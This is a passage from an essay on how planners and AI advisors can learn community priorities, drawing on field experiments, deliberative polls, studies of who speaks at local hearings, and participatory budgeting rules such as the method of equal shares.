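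Both cases showed the same pattern. Poorer households were much more likely to be chosen, and the lists matched consumption slightly less well than a simulated test would have. But the simulated test used fresh data, while the government's actual system relied mainly on information from 2015 and could have classed a family that lost its income in the pandemic as well off. Villages again favored widows, as well as people who had recently been ill. In the second experiment, residents were again more satisfied when they had chosen the recipients. The national program had no comparison group, so its results are weaker evidence.

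### Satisfaction with the same project

Residents' satisfaction is valuable in itself, especially where angry people can stop a program, but it is weaker evidence that a plan is good. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that comes close to separating residents' satisfaction from the quality of the plan.

Each village had to propose two projects for funding, a general one and one chosen by women. A lottery determined whether a village chose its projects at meetings, where hamlet representatives decided, or by a vote. The meetings drew an average of 48 people, and the votes drew about 800, or 79 percent of those eligible. In both groups, the list of possible projects came from smaller meetings in the hamlets.

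For the general project, voting made almost no difference to what villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59 percent of the choices in villages that voted and 61 percent in villages that held meetings. Yet the share of people who felt the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in the villages that voted, and the share who said they would contribute labor, money or food to build it was 17 points higher.

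Taking part in the vote seems to have made people more satisfied. The vote could instead have improved the choice in some way these categories don't capture, but most of the increase in satisfaction remained when Olken controlled for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's own favorite. Satisfaction with the women's projects rose mainly among women, the only people who had voted on them. Approval of the village head and the president did not change, so people were not just happier with government in general.

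Power may still have shifted in ways the choice of project doesn't show. One village head got the project he already wanted by promising another hamlet a road later. Olken looked for such deals across the villages and found no systematic evidence of them, but he surveyed only five households in each. The study also ended before construction, so we don't know whether people who had voted turned up to dig, or whether the projects lasted longer. Residents made the decision in both groups of villages, so the trial can't show whether they chose better than engineers would have.

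The women's projects show how much the results of a vote depend on the list of options. Voting moved these projects toward poorer hamlets, but also toward the types of project that village leaders preferred, such as roads. Olken suspects that leaders had more say over the proposals in poorer hamlets. If so, poor women could vote for a project close to home, but it might not be the kind they would have suggested.

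### Where to put a well

In much of Bangladesh, water from shallow wells contains arsenic, and the safe water is deeper down. An NGO offered villages in two regions up to three deep wells each if they paid about 15 percent of the cost. *How does delegating decisions to communities affect the provision and use* (Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib, 2021) compares three ways of deciding how many wells to build and where. A lottery assigned each participating village to one of the three.

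In the top-down villages, NGO staff gathered information and chose the sites, and residents could only accept or refuse. In the unregulated villages, residents had two weeks to decide in any way they liked, and small groups of influential people, usually men, tended to decide in private. In the consensus villages, residents had to hold an open meeting where women and poor people were represented, and keep talking until everyone agreed. In all the villages, staff tested the water and made sure each site was technically suitable.

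The table shows how much the share of households using safe water rose, in percentage points. The figures come from *When Does Community Participation in Decision-Making Improve Outcomes?* (Habib, Madajewicz and Tompsett, 2023), a follow-up by the same researchers.

| Who chose the sites | Both regions | Gopalganj | Matlab |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO staff | 14 | 21 | 10 |
| Residents, without rules | 15 | 19 | 12 |
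| Residents, by consensus at an open meeting | 27 | 42 | 14 |

Letting residents decide achieved almost nothing unless rules limited the power of the village elite. Villages built about the same number of wells under all three methods, so the difference came from where the wells were and who could use them. A family with a well on its land can keep its neighbors out. NGO staff did not know which families would do this, so they sometimes put wells on inconvenient public land. Residents knew their neighbors better, but without rules, powerful families could put a well where it suited them.

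Consensus doubled the gain in Gopalganj but made little difference in Matlab, where more people already had safe water. Habib and colleagues explain this with a model in which any resident can veto an influential family's choice of site but suffers for it, for example through bad relations with the family later. Residents use the veto only when they stand to gain more than they lose, and in Matlab they had less to gain. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with only 17 to 19 villages per method in each region. Matlab was also less unequal and had smaller, more cohesive villages, and any of these differences could matter.

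The trial had one serious flaw. In one area of Matlab, the project director ignored the lottery and gave the program to every village, which weakens the comparison with villages that got no wells. But the lottery that assigned villages to the three methods worked as planned in both regions.

The researchers measured results by the use of safe water. Residents who had helped pay for a well probably wanted safe water too, so a worse result here does mean a less effective decision. Residents in Matlab also rated decisions made under both participatory methods as less fair than those made by NGO staff, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from Olken's result.

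### What carries over to an AI advisor

None of these trials involved AI, and all took place in Asia, mostly in rural areas. A town council in Europe has different problems and usually more engineers. But the lessons about how people judge and carry out a plan are likely to hold more widely.

Suppose a village committee asks an advisor to check its list of poor households. If the advisor compares the list with predicted consumption, the widows on it will look like mistakes. The advisor should first ask what the committee means by "poor", and then check the list against that definition. It can still point out that the official definition would give a different list, which the committee needs to know if the money comes with conditions. It should also look for real mistakes, for example by asking the committee to review the households it discussed last.

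Khwaja's results seem to support letting residents choose the ends and experts the means, but part of the reason may not apply to a language model. In Khwaja's model, technical decisions get worse under residents' control because an agency with less influence makes less effort. A language model can calculate the slope of a channel just as carefully whether or not the residents have the final say. If lost effort was the problem in Baltistan, residents who work with an AI advisor could keep control of technical decisions with less loss of quality. But the maintenance scores would also fit residents simply choosing worse designs, in which case the problem would remain. The human engineers who check the advisor's work might also lose interest if residents keep overruling them.

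In Bangladesh, an advisor choosing sites for wells would have been in much the same position as the NGO staff. It could have calculated each household's walking distance, but it could not have worked out which landowner would lock the gate, and landowners had a reason to hide this. It would do better to present the distances at the meeting and let residents choose the site. It could also recommend that women and poor people be represented, but somebody with authority has to enforce this. Mansuri and Rao conclude more generally that participatory projects cannot make up for a weak state and need strong central support. An advisor does not change that, because somebody still has to drill the well and test the water.

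A town that tries an AI advisor will probably ask residents afterwards whether they are happy with the plan. Olken's results suggest that taking part could make residents happier with a plan even if it is no better. It is also unclear whether talking to a chatbot would have the same effect as casting a vote. The town would learn more by checking after a few years, as Khwaja's surveyors did, whether what it built still works and whether anyone is looking after it.

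## Should the advisor follow first opinions or considered ones?

What residents say they want also depends on when someone asks them. The mothers in Arnstein's surveys who asked for playgrounds, and the people in the invented town who first wanted the hall, were sincere but missing some facts. Their answers were stated priorities, which are what people say they want at the time. Considered priorities are what they say after learning the facts and discussing them with others. An advisor that writes down the first answer may commit a town to something its residents would soon stop wanting. But considered priorities take time and money to find out, and anyone who claims to know them without asking can justify almost any plan.

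### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to measure considered priorities. The method gives a representative group of people time to learn about a question. An ordinary poll also reaches a representative group, but most of its members have had little reason to study the question, while the experts who have studied it don't represent the public.

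The organizers draw a random sample of the population and survey it before anyone has seen any materials. They then give the participants a briefing with arguments for and against each option. An advisory committee of people with opposing views checks the briefing and the questionnaire. Its members have to agree that the materials treat every side fairly, but they don't have to agree on the right answer.

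Next, the participants meet for between a day and a long weekend. They split into small groups, each with a moderator trained not to reveal any opinion, and go through the arguments. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The groups don't vote or write joint recommendations, as members of a citizens' assembly would. At the end, everyone answers the original questionnaire again in private, and the organizers compare the two sets of answers. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussions, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

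### Sewage works and a town square in Zeguo

Zeguo is a township in eastern China with about 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants. In 2005 its officials had about 40 million yuan to spend on a list of 30 infrastructure projects that would cost 137 million yuan in total. They promised to fund the projects rated highest in a deliberative poll. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes what happened.

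The organizers picked 275 people at random from a household registration list and offered them 50 yuan, about $6, to attend. Of these, 257 came and 235 completed both questionnaires. They met in 16 groups led by local schoolteachers and rated each project from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 10 (extremely important). The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
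| Sewage treatment, whole town (early stage) | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Sewage treatment, Danyan | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Sewage treatment, Muyu | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Wenchang Main Avenue, a road crossing many villages | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Citizen Park, for recreation | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Rebuilding Donghe Road | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Wenchang Park, a kind of town square (second stage) | 5.2 | 3.5 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the one for Citizen Park. Across the 30 projects, ratings tended to rise for those that would benefit the whole township and fall for those that would benefit only a few villages (a correlation of 0.66). Fishkin and colleagues see this as growth in public spirit, but some participants may simply have learned that the sewage works would serve their own village too.

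The sample had flaws. Two thirds of the participants were men, because households could choose who answered, and the registration list probably left out most migrants. Many people also skipped projects, so each comparison includes between 81 and 167 people.

The township's party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, was surprised that sewage treatment rated so high and roads so low. According to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*, 84 of the 92 deputies in the local people's congress approved the list. The township built all 12 top-rated projects and, by the time the study came out, none of the others. In 2008 it held another poll, this time on its whole budget. Most of the deputies watched, then adjusted the budget based on what they saw.

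Few consultations have such a direct effect. One-party rule helped, because the officials who made the promise had the authority to keep it. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China*, by Baogang He and Mark Warren, describes leaders who rely on such discussions to make their decisions legitimate. Jiang was open about this, saying he had given up some power over the final decision and gained more back.

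### What Texans wanted from their power companies

In the 1990s, Texas required electric utilities to consult the public before asking permission to build or acquire new sources of energy. The state's regulator wanted them to consult scientific samples of people who had been given a chance to learn about the issue first, according to *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (University of Texas at Austin, 1998). Eight utilities held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, each with about 175 to 250 customers. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) compares the results.

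Before the meetings, more than half of the customers wanted their utility to pursue renewable energy first, while between 5 and 25 percent preferred to reduce the need for electricity through efficiency. Afterward, more people put efficiency first in every poll, and in many polls fewer put renewables first. Customers still supported renewables. The median amount they said they would add to their monthly bill for renewable energy went from between $1 and $5, depending on the utility, to between $1.50 and $6.50. For efficiency, the median had been zero in all but one poll and rose to between $1 and $3. Lehr and colleagues, who watched more than 100 of the small-group discussions, think customers realized that renewables could not yet meet all the demand and that efficiency was cheap and easy to start on.

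After the meetings, customers' choices between energy sources had changed more than their answers about values, such as how much it matters to have enough electricity. That supports part of Christiano's division between ends and means. New facts are more likely to change which project people ask for than what they want it to achieve. But customers' values also changed, since they cared less about getting the lowest possible price, and in some polls the drop was fairly large.

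Some people who seem to change their minds may only have learned what the current situation is. In Houston, the share of customers who wanted their utility to use more renewable energy rose from 51 to 76 percent, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Lehr and colleagues omit the earlier answers on whether utilities were doing enough, because most participants did not yet know how much renewable energy their utility was developing. A customer could have wanted the same amount all along and asked for "more" only after learning how little there was.

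The utilities began including renewable energy in their plans, and a 1999 state law required for-profit electricity retailers to get about 3 percent of their supply from renewables by 2009. By 2003, companies had installed more than 1,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity in Texas. Lehr and colleagues say it would be "disingenuous" to credit the polls alone. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* also cites better technology and ranchers and oil producers who saw that wind could make money.

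### Republicans and Democrats in one hotel

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a weekend in Dallas deliberating about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, at an event called America in One Room. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on 26 proposals that had sharply divided the parties. On each proposal, at least 15 percent of Republicans started at one end of a scale from 0 to 10 and at least 15 percent of Democrats started at the other, and most members of each party who had a view leaned toward their own party's end.

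The gap between the average Republican and the average Democrat narrowed on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The control group hardly changed. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62 to 21 percent.

The gap between the parties can narrow without the two sides meeting in the middle. The share of Democrats who opposed admitting fewer refugees rose from 58 to 75 percent, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

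Researchers and a foundation ran the event as an experiment, so no public decision depended on it. They surveyed both groups again ten months later. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the participants' policy views had moved much of the way back, and that the remaining effect seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. The weekend did affect how people planned to vote. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 in the control group.

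Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinions don't undermine a consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the issues are fresh. That is reasonable if a council decides soon afterward, but less reassuring for a project that residents will pay for over 20 years, since opponents could later say truthfully that even the people who recommended it no longer want it.

### Do people learn, or follow the experts and each other?

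Fishkin co-wrote the studies of both Zeguo and America in One Room and owns the trademark on the method, so the evidence deserves a close look. Considered priorities may just be the experts' priorities, because experts write the briefing and answer the questions. In *When the Heat Meets Democracy*, Tamara Ehs (2026) describes officials who use participation to win trust and compliance because they assume people lack knowledge. Such officials are likely to conclude that participants have learned whenever they move toward the experts' views, and that the briefing has failed whenever they move away.

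The main safeguard is to have opponents check the materials, as they did in Texas. Zeguo's safeguard was weaker. Local officials, including the deputy head of the propaganda department, organized the experts who drafted the briefing, although Fishkin's team helped and the briefing gave arguments on both sides. Participants still marked down the town square, which its backers had promoted as good for the town's image. But they could rate only the 30 projects that officials had designed, and a balanced briefing can't make up for leaving out a better project.

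In America in One Room, opinions moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects, which makes a partisan slant in the briefing less likely. But participants may still have shifted toward the views of experts, which don't all fall on one side politically. For example, Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership rose from 23 to 62 percent, and economists tend to favor such trade agreements. Participants can reasonably agree with economists after hearing the best case against them, but they can hear that case only if someone who believes it helps write the briefing.

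The other worry is group pressure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion pushes groups toward a more extreme version of the view they started with, because members hear more arguments for the majority's side and want to fit in. His evidence comes largely from mock juries, which have to reach a verdict, whereas participants in a deliberative poll reach no verdict and give their final answers privately.

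In Zeguo, Fishkin and colleagues sorted the projects into ten categories and checked how the views of each of the 16 groups had changed in each category. The groups moved away from the middle of the scale in 47.5 percent of the 160 cases, about what chance would produce. One entry in this count looks wrong, because it shows no group becoming more extreme on sewage treatment even though average support rose from 8.3 to 9.2. Correcting it could raise the total to as much as 57.5 percent, which is still far too low to support a general law that deliberation makes groups more extreme.

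They also tried to separate learning from conformity, with this equation for each participant's change in rating:

P₂ − P₁ = g₀ + g₁K + g₂(P₁ − G) + u

P₁ and P₂ are the participant's first and second ratings, K is the score on a knowledge quiz at the end of the day, G is the average first rating of the other people in the group, and u is everything else. A negative g₂ means people moved toward their group. If g₁ has the same sign as the overall change in opinion, the best-informed participants contributed most to that change.

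Both patterns appeared in all six categories tested. But when the researchers entered P₁ and G separately, almost all of the group's apparent influence came from P₁. This can happen without any group pressure, because people who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time.

The evidence of learning is also weaker than it looks. Knowledge was clearly linked to opinion change in three of the six categories, and sewage treatment, the most striking result of the day, was not one of them. The quiz had only four questions, such as how many parks the township had, and someone could answer them all correctly without knowing anything about sewage. The average share of correct answers rose from 31 to 42 percent.

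One Texas utility, Central Power and Light, surveyed its participants again more than a year after their meeting, away from the group. They still accepted a charge of 25 to 50 cents a month for a wind farm. Peer pressure can't easily explain that answer, although the charge was tiny and the utility supplied the information.

Reading isn't enough, and this may be the most awkward finding for an AI advisor. Fishkin and colleagues note that when researchers gave some people only the information, their opinions changed little or not at all. A chatbot may not replace the discussion either. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), conversations with models did not narrow partisan gaps, although deliberative polls had.

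### Why should everyone else accept the result?

Even if the participants in Zeguo learned and changed their minds for good reasons, more than 200,000 other people in the township did not take part. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that letting such a group decide for everyone would make a political system less legitimate. In Lafont's view, a decision has to be good, and citizens also have to convince one another that it is.

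Supporters of these groups say that the random sample mirrors the public and deliberation filters out uninformed opinions. Lafont replies that no single argument justifies both. If the group should decide because its judgment is better, experts might judge better still, and nobody has shown that a representative sample is the best choice. If it should decide because its members are like everyone else, deliberation is a problem, since it changes their views while other people's stay the same. A resident who still wants the town square would have to defer blindly to people who no longer agree with them.

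Deference to the participants is less blind if they publish their reasons. A resident of Zeguo who learned why the sewage works had overtaken the square in the ratings could agree or argue back. Private questionnaires protect people from pressure, but they collect only ratings, so somebody has to record the reasons separately.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a later reply to critics, Lafont defends using these groups to help the wider public take part. In *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020) doubt that this can work on its own, because a group's careful conclusions have little effect on public debate when politics is polarized and partisan.

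Some European cities have found a practical compromise in which assemblies only advise, but the city has to answer them. According to Ehs, policymakers in Brussels must publish a roadmap within three months of an assembly's report and account for what they have delivered after twelve months. Milan has two months to respond. Residents who didn't take part can then examine the official answer and vote out the politicians who gave it. This doesn't fully satisfy Lafont's demand that citizens convince one another, but nobody has to accept a recommendation just because a sample of strangers made it.

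### What an advisor could do in an ordinary committee

Most town committees can't recruit a random sample or set aside a weekend, but they can still use the easier parts of the method. Suppose nine committee members want to spend a grant on a car park. The advisor could first ask each member to rate the options privately, then send them facts they lack, such as a count of empty parking spaces, and the best case for and against each option. A supporter and an opponent of the car park should both check this material. After the members discuss the options, they rate them again in private.

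The record should include both answers, with dates and reasons. It might show that on March 3 seven of the nine wanted the car park, that on March 17, after seeing the count, four did, and that two of those four said the count had missed market day. If they are right, the advisor's fact was misleading and somebody should count again.

The plan should normally follow the second answer, because the members gave it knowing more and can explain it. The first answer is still useful to the council because it suggests what neighbors who haven't seen the count may think, and therefore what the plan has to explain to them. If the second answer is the same as the first, the advisor should write the plan that way. It would be steering to keep producing new facts until the members gave in, even if every fact were true.

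When there is no time to ask twice, the advisor should write down the members' first answer and make clear that they gave it without the missing facts. It shouldn't predict what they would have said with those facts and put that in the plan. Jiang knew Zeguo and the Texas utilities knew their customers, but neither expected the results they got. The committee could use a model with information on a hundred other car parks to learn what changed people's minds elsewhere, but the model's predictions would not account for market day unless somebody mentioned it.

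## Whose priorities count when a community is divided?

Asking the nine committee members twice would show what they want. But the council will read their plan as what the town wants, and people in the town disagree. Somebody has to decide whose views to collect and how to combine them, and either decision can change what counts as "the community's priorities".

### Who turns up

Almost half of mayors rank neighborhood meetings among the top two ways they learn what residents think, according to Einstein, Palmer and Glick's *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). To find out who speaks at local meetings, they read the 2015 to 2017 minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Massachusetts law requires detailed minutes, and most towns in the area record each speaker's name and address. The researchers found 3,123 speakers across all hearings on developments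 of more than one home and matched 2,580 of them to the state's voter file.

| Measure | Speakers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 (other voters) |
| Women | 43% | 51% (other voters) |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 (other voters) |
| Share of elections they voted in | 50% | 27% (other voters) |
| Homeowners, Arlington only | 78% | 61% (town population) |
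| Support for housing | 15% of comments backed the project | 56% of voters backed an affordable housing law |

The ownership figures come from property records for 85 speakers in one town, Arlington, because the voter file does not record home ownership.

Sixty-three percent of the comments opposed the proposed homes, and the rest were neutral or in favor. The comparison is with votes in a 2010 referendum on repealing a state law that lets developers bypass local zoning if they include enough affordable homes. The two questions differ, since a person can support the law and still object to a particular building next door. But the gap between votes and comments appeared almost everywhere. In Cambridge, 80 percent voted to keep the law, but only 40 percent of comments supported new housing.

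A town might try to fix this by recruiting more young people and women to its committee. The committee would then look more like the town, but its balance of opinion might not change, because a speaker's age and sex did not clearly predict whether they opposed a project. Einstein and colleagues think people come because of what they stand to lose. A new building brings traffic and noise to a few neighbors, while the benefit of slightly cheaper housing is spread over a whole region. A lottery like the ones citizens' assemblies use should help more, because it also invites people with no strong reason to come, although they can still decline.

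Unrepresentative speakers can still be right about the facts. A woman in Newburyport told her board that one street already flooded and that nobody had assessed the effect on existing homes. An advisor should check a report like that, whoever makes it. But the number of people who object at a hearing is poor evidence of how many object in the town.

California cities show a pattern similar to Boston's. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, matched more than 100,000 speakers at council meetings in 115 California cities to voter records. Speakers were on average four years older than other registered voters, and 62 percent of speakers were white, compared with 46 percent of other voters. Speakers were also slightly more likely to own homes, at 74 percent to 70 percent, a much smaller gap than in Arlington. Only about one registered voter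 in a thousand speaks at a council meeting in a given year. When cities stopped allowing remote participation, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Putting a meeting online may therefore bring in more people of the same kind.

Residents may still feel that these speakers represent them. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces VoicesView, an AI tool that finds public comments on a topic, summarizes them and links each statement in the summary to the comment behind it. The researchers had 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle try it. Beforehand, 49 percent thought that the people who comment at meetings speak up for concerns they share, and afterward 62 percent did. The share who felt that local government heard their voice also rose, from 28 to 46 percent, although neither council had done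 anything new. A town that introduced such a tool could easily mistake a similar rise in feeling heard for a gain in residents' influence.

Not everyone wants equal representation. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that the public prefers to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Learning about unequal participation made respondents only slightly more willing to hear from a renter. An advisor that gave renters' comments extra weight without saying so would be steering, even if it had good reasons. It can instead tell the committee that 39 percent of the town rents and that two of the 30 speakers were renters, and ask whether the committee wants to hear from more renters before it decides.

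### Ten roads, or six roads and four parks

Even if everyone took part, a town would still have to combine their views. Suppose 100 residents have 100,000 to spend, and every project on the list costs 10,000. Sixty residents want only road projects and 40 want only parks. Most participatory budgets fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Each road project has 60 votes and each park has 40, so the town gets ten road projects and no parks.

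The town could instead give each resident an equal share of the money, 1,000, to spend on projects they voted for. The road supporters have 60,000 between them and the park supporters have 40,000, so the town gets six road projects and four parks. Residents' preferences are the same under both plans, and both plans reflect what they said they wanted.

Real voters often support several projects that cost different amounts, so a town needs a procedure for spending the shares. In 2021 Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron proposed the method of equal shares, which Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, describe as follows. Let c be a project's cost and rᵢ the money that supporter i has left. The project's price ρ is the smallest amount for which

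Σ min(rᵢ, ρ) ≥ c

where the sum runs over everyone who voted for the project. Each supporter pays ρ, or everything they have left if that is less. The method funds the project with the lowest price, deducts the payments and repeats until no project's supporters can afford it. In the invented town, a road project costs each supporter about 167 and a park costs each supporter 250. The roads therefore go first, but after six of them their supporters have nothing left, and the remaining money pays for parks.

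*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* describes how supporters split a project's cost when they have already spent different amounts. Five people who vote for a project costing €50 would normally pay €10 each. If one of them has spent everything on earlier projects, the other four pay €12.50 each.

Wieliczka, in Poland, became the first town to use the method of equal shares in April 2023, when 6,586 residents voted on how to spend 1 million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. The method funded 30 of the 64 projects. In *Wieliczka Zielony Milion*, Flis, Faliszewski, Peters and colleagues (2023) applied the usual count to the same ballots. It would have funded nothing in the south of the municipality and left 28 percent of voters with none of the projects they had voted for, compared with 18 percent under equal shares. The team includes the method's inventors, and people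 might have voted differently or proposed other projects if they had expected the usual count.

The shares were also less equal in practice than the method's name suggests. Half of the voters chose only one project, and if it lost, the method could not spend their share. In simulations with ballots from Warsaw, the simplest version spends only 60 to 70 percent of the budget. Towns usually solve this by raising each voter's share on paper until the winning projects use up nearly all of the real budget. In Wieliczka, it rose from about 151 złoty to 313. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* warns that a large increase lets some voters spend much more than others. Asking everyone to vote for at least three projects reduces the problem.

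Aarau, in Switzerland, asked voters to support at least three projects when it used the method of equal shares later that year to distribute 50,000 francs. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, report that 17 of the 33 projects won, compared with 7 under the usual count. But "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, with support from a third of the voters, lost because it would have taken 40 percent of the budget. The researchers, who helped to design the process, found that voters preferred equal shares and thought it fairer.

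The case for majority voting is stronger when the town needs one large project. Suppose 60 of the 100 residents want a flood wall that costs 70,000. If each resident controls an equal share of 1,000, those 60 have only 60,000 and cannot buy the wall while the other 40 spend their shares on parks. Some projects may also be useful only in combination. For example, six sections of a ten-section road are of little use to anyone. A committee could reasonably prefer equal shares for playgrounds and benches and a majority vote for the flood wall.

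The rule can matter even when a group chooses only one option. Flanigan and Volić give an example in which 11 people rank four options.

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | D | A | C |
| 4 | C | A | B | D |
| 1 | A | C | B | D |
| 1 | A | C | D | B |

Option A beats each of the others in a direct comparison, including B by 6 to 5. If a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1, B wins with 20 points to A's 19. If the group repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places and moves those votes to each person's next choice, D drops out, then A, and C beats B by 6 to 5. A chair could truthfully report A, B or C as the group's favorite.

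No rule removes the difficulty completely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking can always meet three modest conditions: no single person dictates the result, the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and the group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. But such conflicts seem uncommon in real elections. Flanigan and Volić report that in a database of about 3,000 elections, direct comparisons and repeated elimination picked the same winner more than 99 percent of the time. Budgets are different, as the cases of Wieliczka and Aarau show, because a rule that favors the majority can do so again with every project.

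An advisor that turns a list of votes into a draft budget should tell the group which rule it used, and show the result under the other rule if it differs. Ideally the group chooses the rule before anyone votes, because afterward everybody knows which rule helps their side. A developer who trains a model on group approval faces the same choice when combining the members' ratings into one reward.

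### People who have no vote

Equal shares protects a minority that can vote, but a plan also affects people who can't. The bigger drains in the invented town might carry storm water away faster and flood a village downstream. The engineers' score for "flood damage avoided" would leave out that flood if they counted only damage in the town. Future residents will live with the drains but cannot come to the meeting, and neither can renters who already left because they couldn't afford to stay.

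The usual argument for local control is that residents live with the result. They use the road, put up with the building work and often pay for repairs, as the villagers in Baltistan did. They also know things about the place that outsiders don't. Economists add that needs and tastes differ from town to town, and that local officials can respond to them better.

But that argument covers only the effects on residents. If a plan benefits them but harms other people, they may choose it even when it does more harm than good overall. Some of the best evidence comes from housing. In *Warding Off Development*, Mast (2022) studied American towns that switched from at-large elections, where everyone votes for councillors who represent the whole town, to ward elections, where each neighborhood elects its own councillor. The other councillors often defer to that person on projects in the neighborhood.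 Mast compared 238 switches with towns that kept at-large elections. Housing permits had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch, but afterward they fell by about 20 percent in the towns that switched, and by more in whiter and richer ones.

The towns did not switch to ward elections at random, but housing was rarely the reason. Many switched because white majorities had used at-large elections to keep minorities off the council, and courts or new laws forced a change. Other studies have found that ward elections increase minority representation. So the same reform gave representation to people the majority had shut out and made it harder to build homes for future residents. Moving decisions up to the whole town is also risky, because an at-large majority can protect its own neighborhoods and put unwanted projects elsewhere.

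Sometimes the plan is about a minority's rights. Many Swiss municipalities used to send residents an official description of each immigrant applying for citizenship, then let residents vote on each application. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2011) found that an applicant's country of origin affected the vote more than language skills, integration or economic position. The share of "no" votes was about 40 percent higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer parts of Europe.

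In the early 2000s, rulings by the Swiss Federal Court led most municipalities to move decisions on citizenship applications from voters to elected councils. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019) followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and found that the naturalization rate rose by about 50 percent in the first year after the change and by more than 100 percent in later years. They attribute the increase to accountability. Voters could reject a qualified applicant without giving a reason, while a council had to justify a rejection in writing and a court could overturn it. Consistent with this explanation, the increase was greatest for the most marginalized groups.

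The Swiss case suggests that a group should have to give reasons when its plan restricts what other people may do, and that someone outside the group should be able to review those reasons. The decisions themselves stayed local, so the case is not an argument for handing them to distant experts. An advisor can ask for the reasons while it drafts, because members should know before the vote if they have none they would be willing to publish.

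A model could also represent people who are absent. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested this with an assembly of 19 students discussing sustainability on their campus. The tool transcribed the conversation and generated comments from the point of view of absent groups. The students and facilitators said it raised perspectives they had not considered, but some of its comments were too general, and they worried about relying on it too much. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) discusses models that vote for people who would otherwise abstain, and argues that proportional rules such as equal shares limit the damage from the models' biases. Even so, such a vote counts a prediction as if it were a person's choice. A simulated villager can usefully prompt the committee to ask where the water will go, but somebody should then ask the villagers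 themselves.

### The person at the keyboard

Often the advisor hears from only one person, perhaps the chair, a clerk or a planning official, who might type, "Residents oppose the apartments. Write our response to the developer." The advisor cannot observe whether the first sentence is true. The chair may honestly believe it. In many of the Massachusetts towns, a chair who sat through the hearings would have heard mostly opposition and could easily have concluded that residents in general felt the same way.

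The advisor can ask how the chair knows. The draft's wording should depend on whether the evidence is a vote of all the members, a survey or an impression from one noisy evening. If the chair's evidence is that 19 of the 30 speakers on May 12 objected, the draft should give those numbers and the date so that the developer and the council can judge what they show. Links to the original comments also help, but they have limits. VoicesView bases each summary on about ten comments, so a reader can check that somebody made a point but can't tell how many people agree with it.

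Sometimes the chair won't know, or the letter has to go out that afternoon. The advisor can still write it in the name of whoever made the decision. "The planning committee opposes the apartments" is accurate if the committee voted to oppose them. If it hasn't voted, the letter should come from the chair.

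## What have experiments with AI in group deliberation found?

An AI advisor can learn what a group thinks directly from its members instead of relying on the chair's account. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, Science, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in this field, which involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Each member of a group wrote privately to an AI system, which then drafted a text for all of them to criticize. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose ideas also underlie communicative planning. It does the job of a caucus mediator, who meets each party separately and then proposes something they might all accept.

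### From five opinions to one statement

Most groups had five members, who discussed three questions in about an hour. A typical question was whether the country should lower the voting age to 16. Each member spent five minutes writing an opinion, which averaged 65 words. A language model then wrote 16 possible group statements. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

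A second, smaller model predicted how each member would rank the 16 statements. This is a reward model, a model trained to predict how people will rate a text. Its training data were earlier participants' rankings, split into pairs of statements. If r(i, s) is the model's score for how much member i would agree with statement s, then the predicted chance that the member prefers s to another statement t is

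P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i, s) − r(i, t))))

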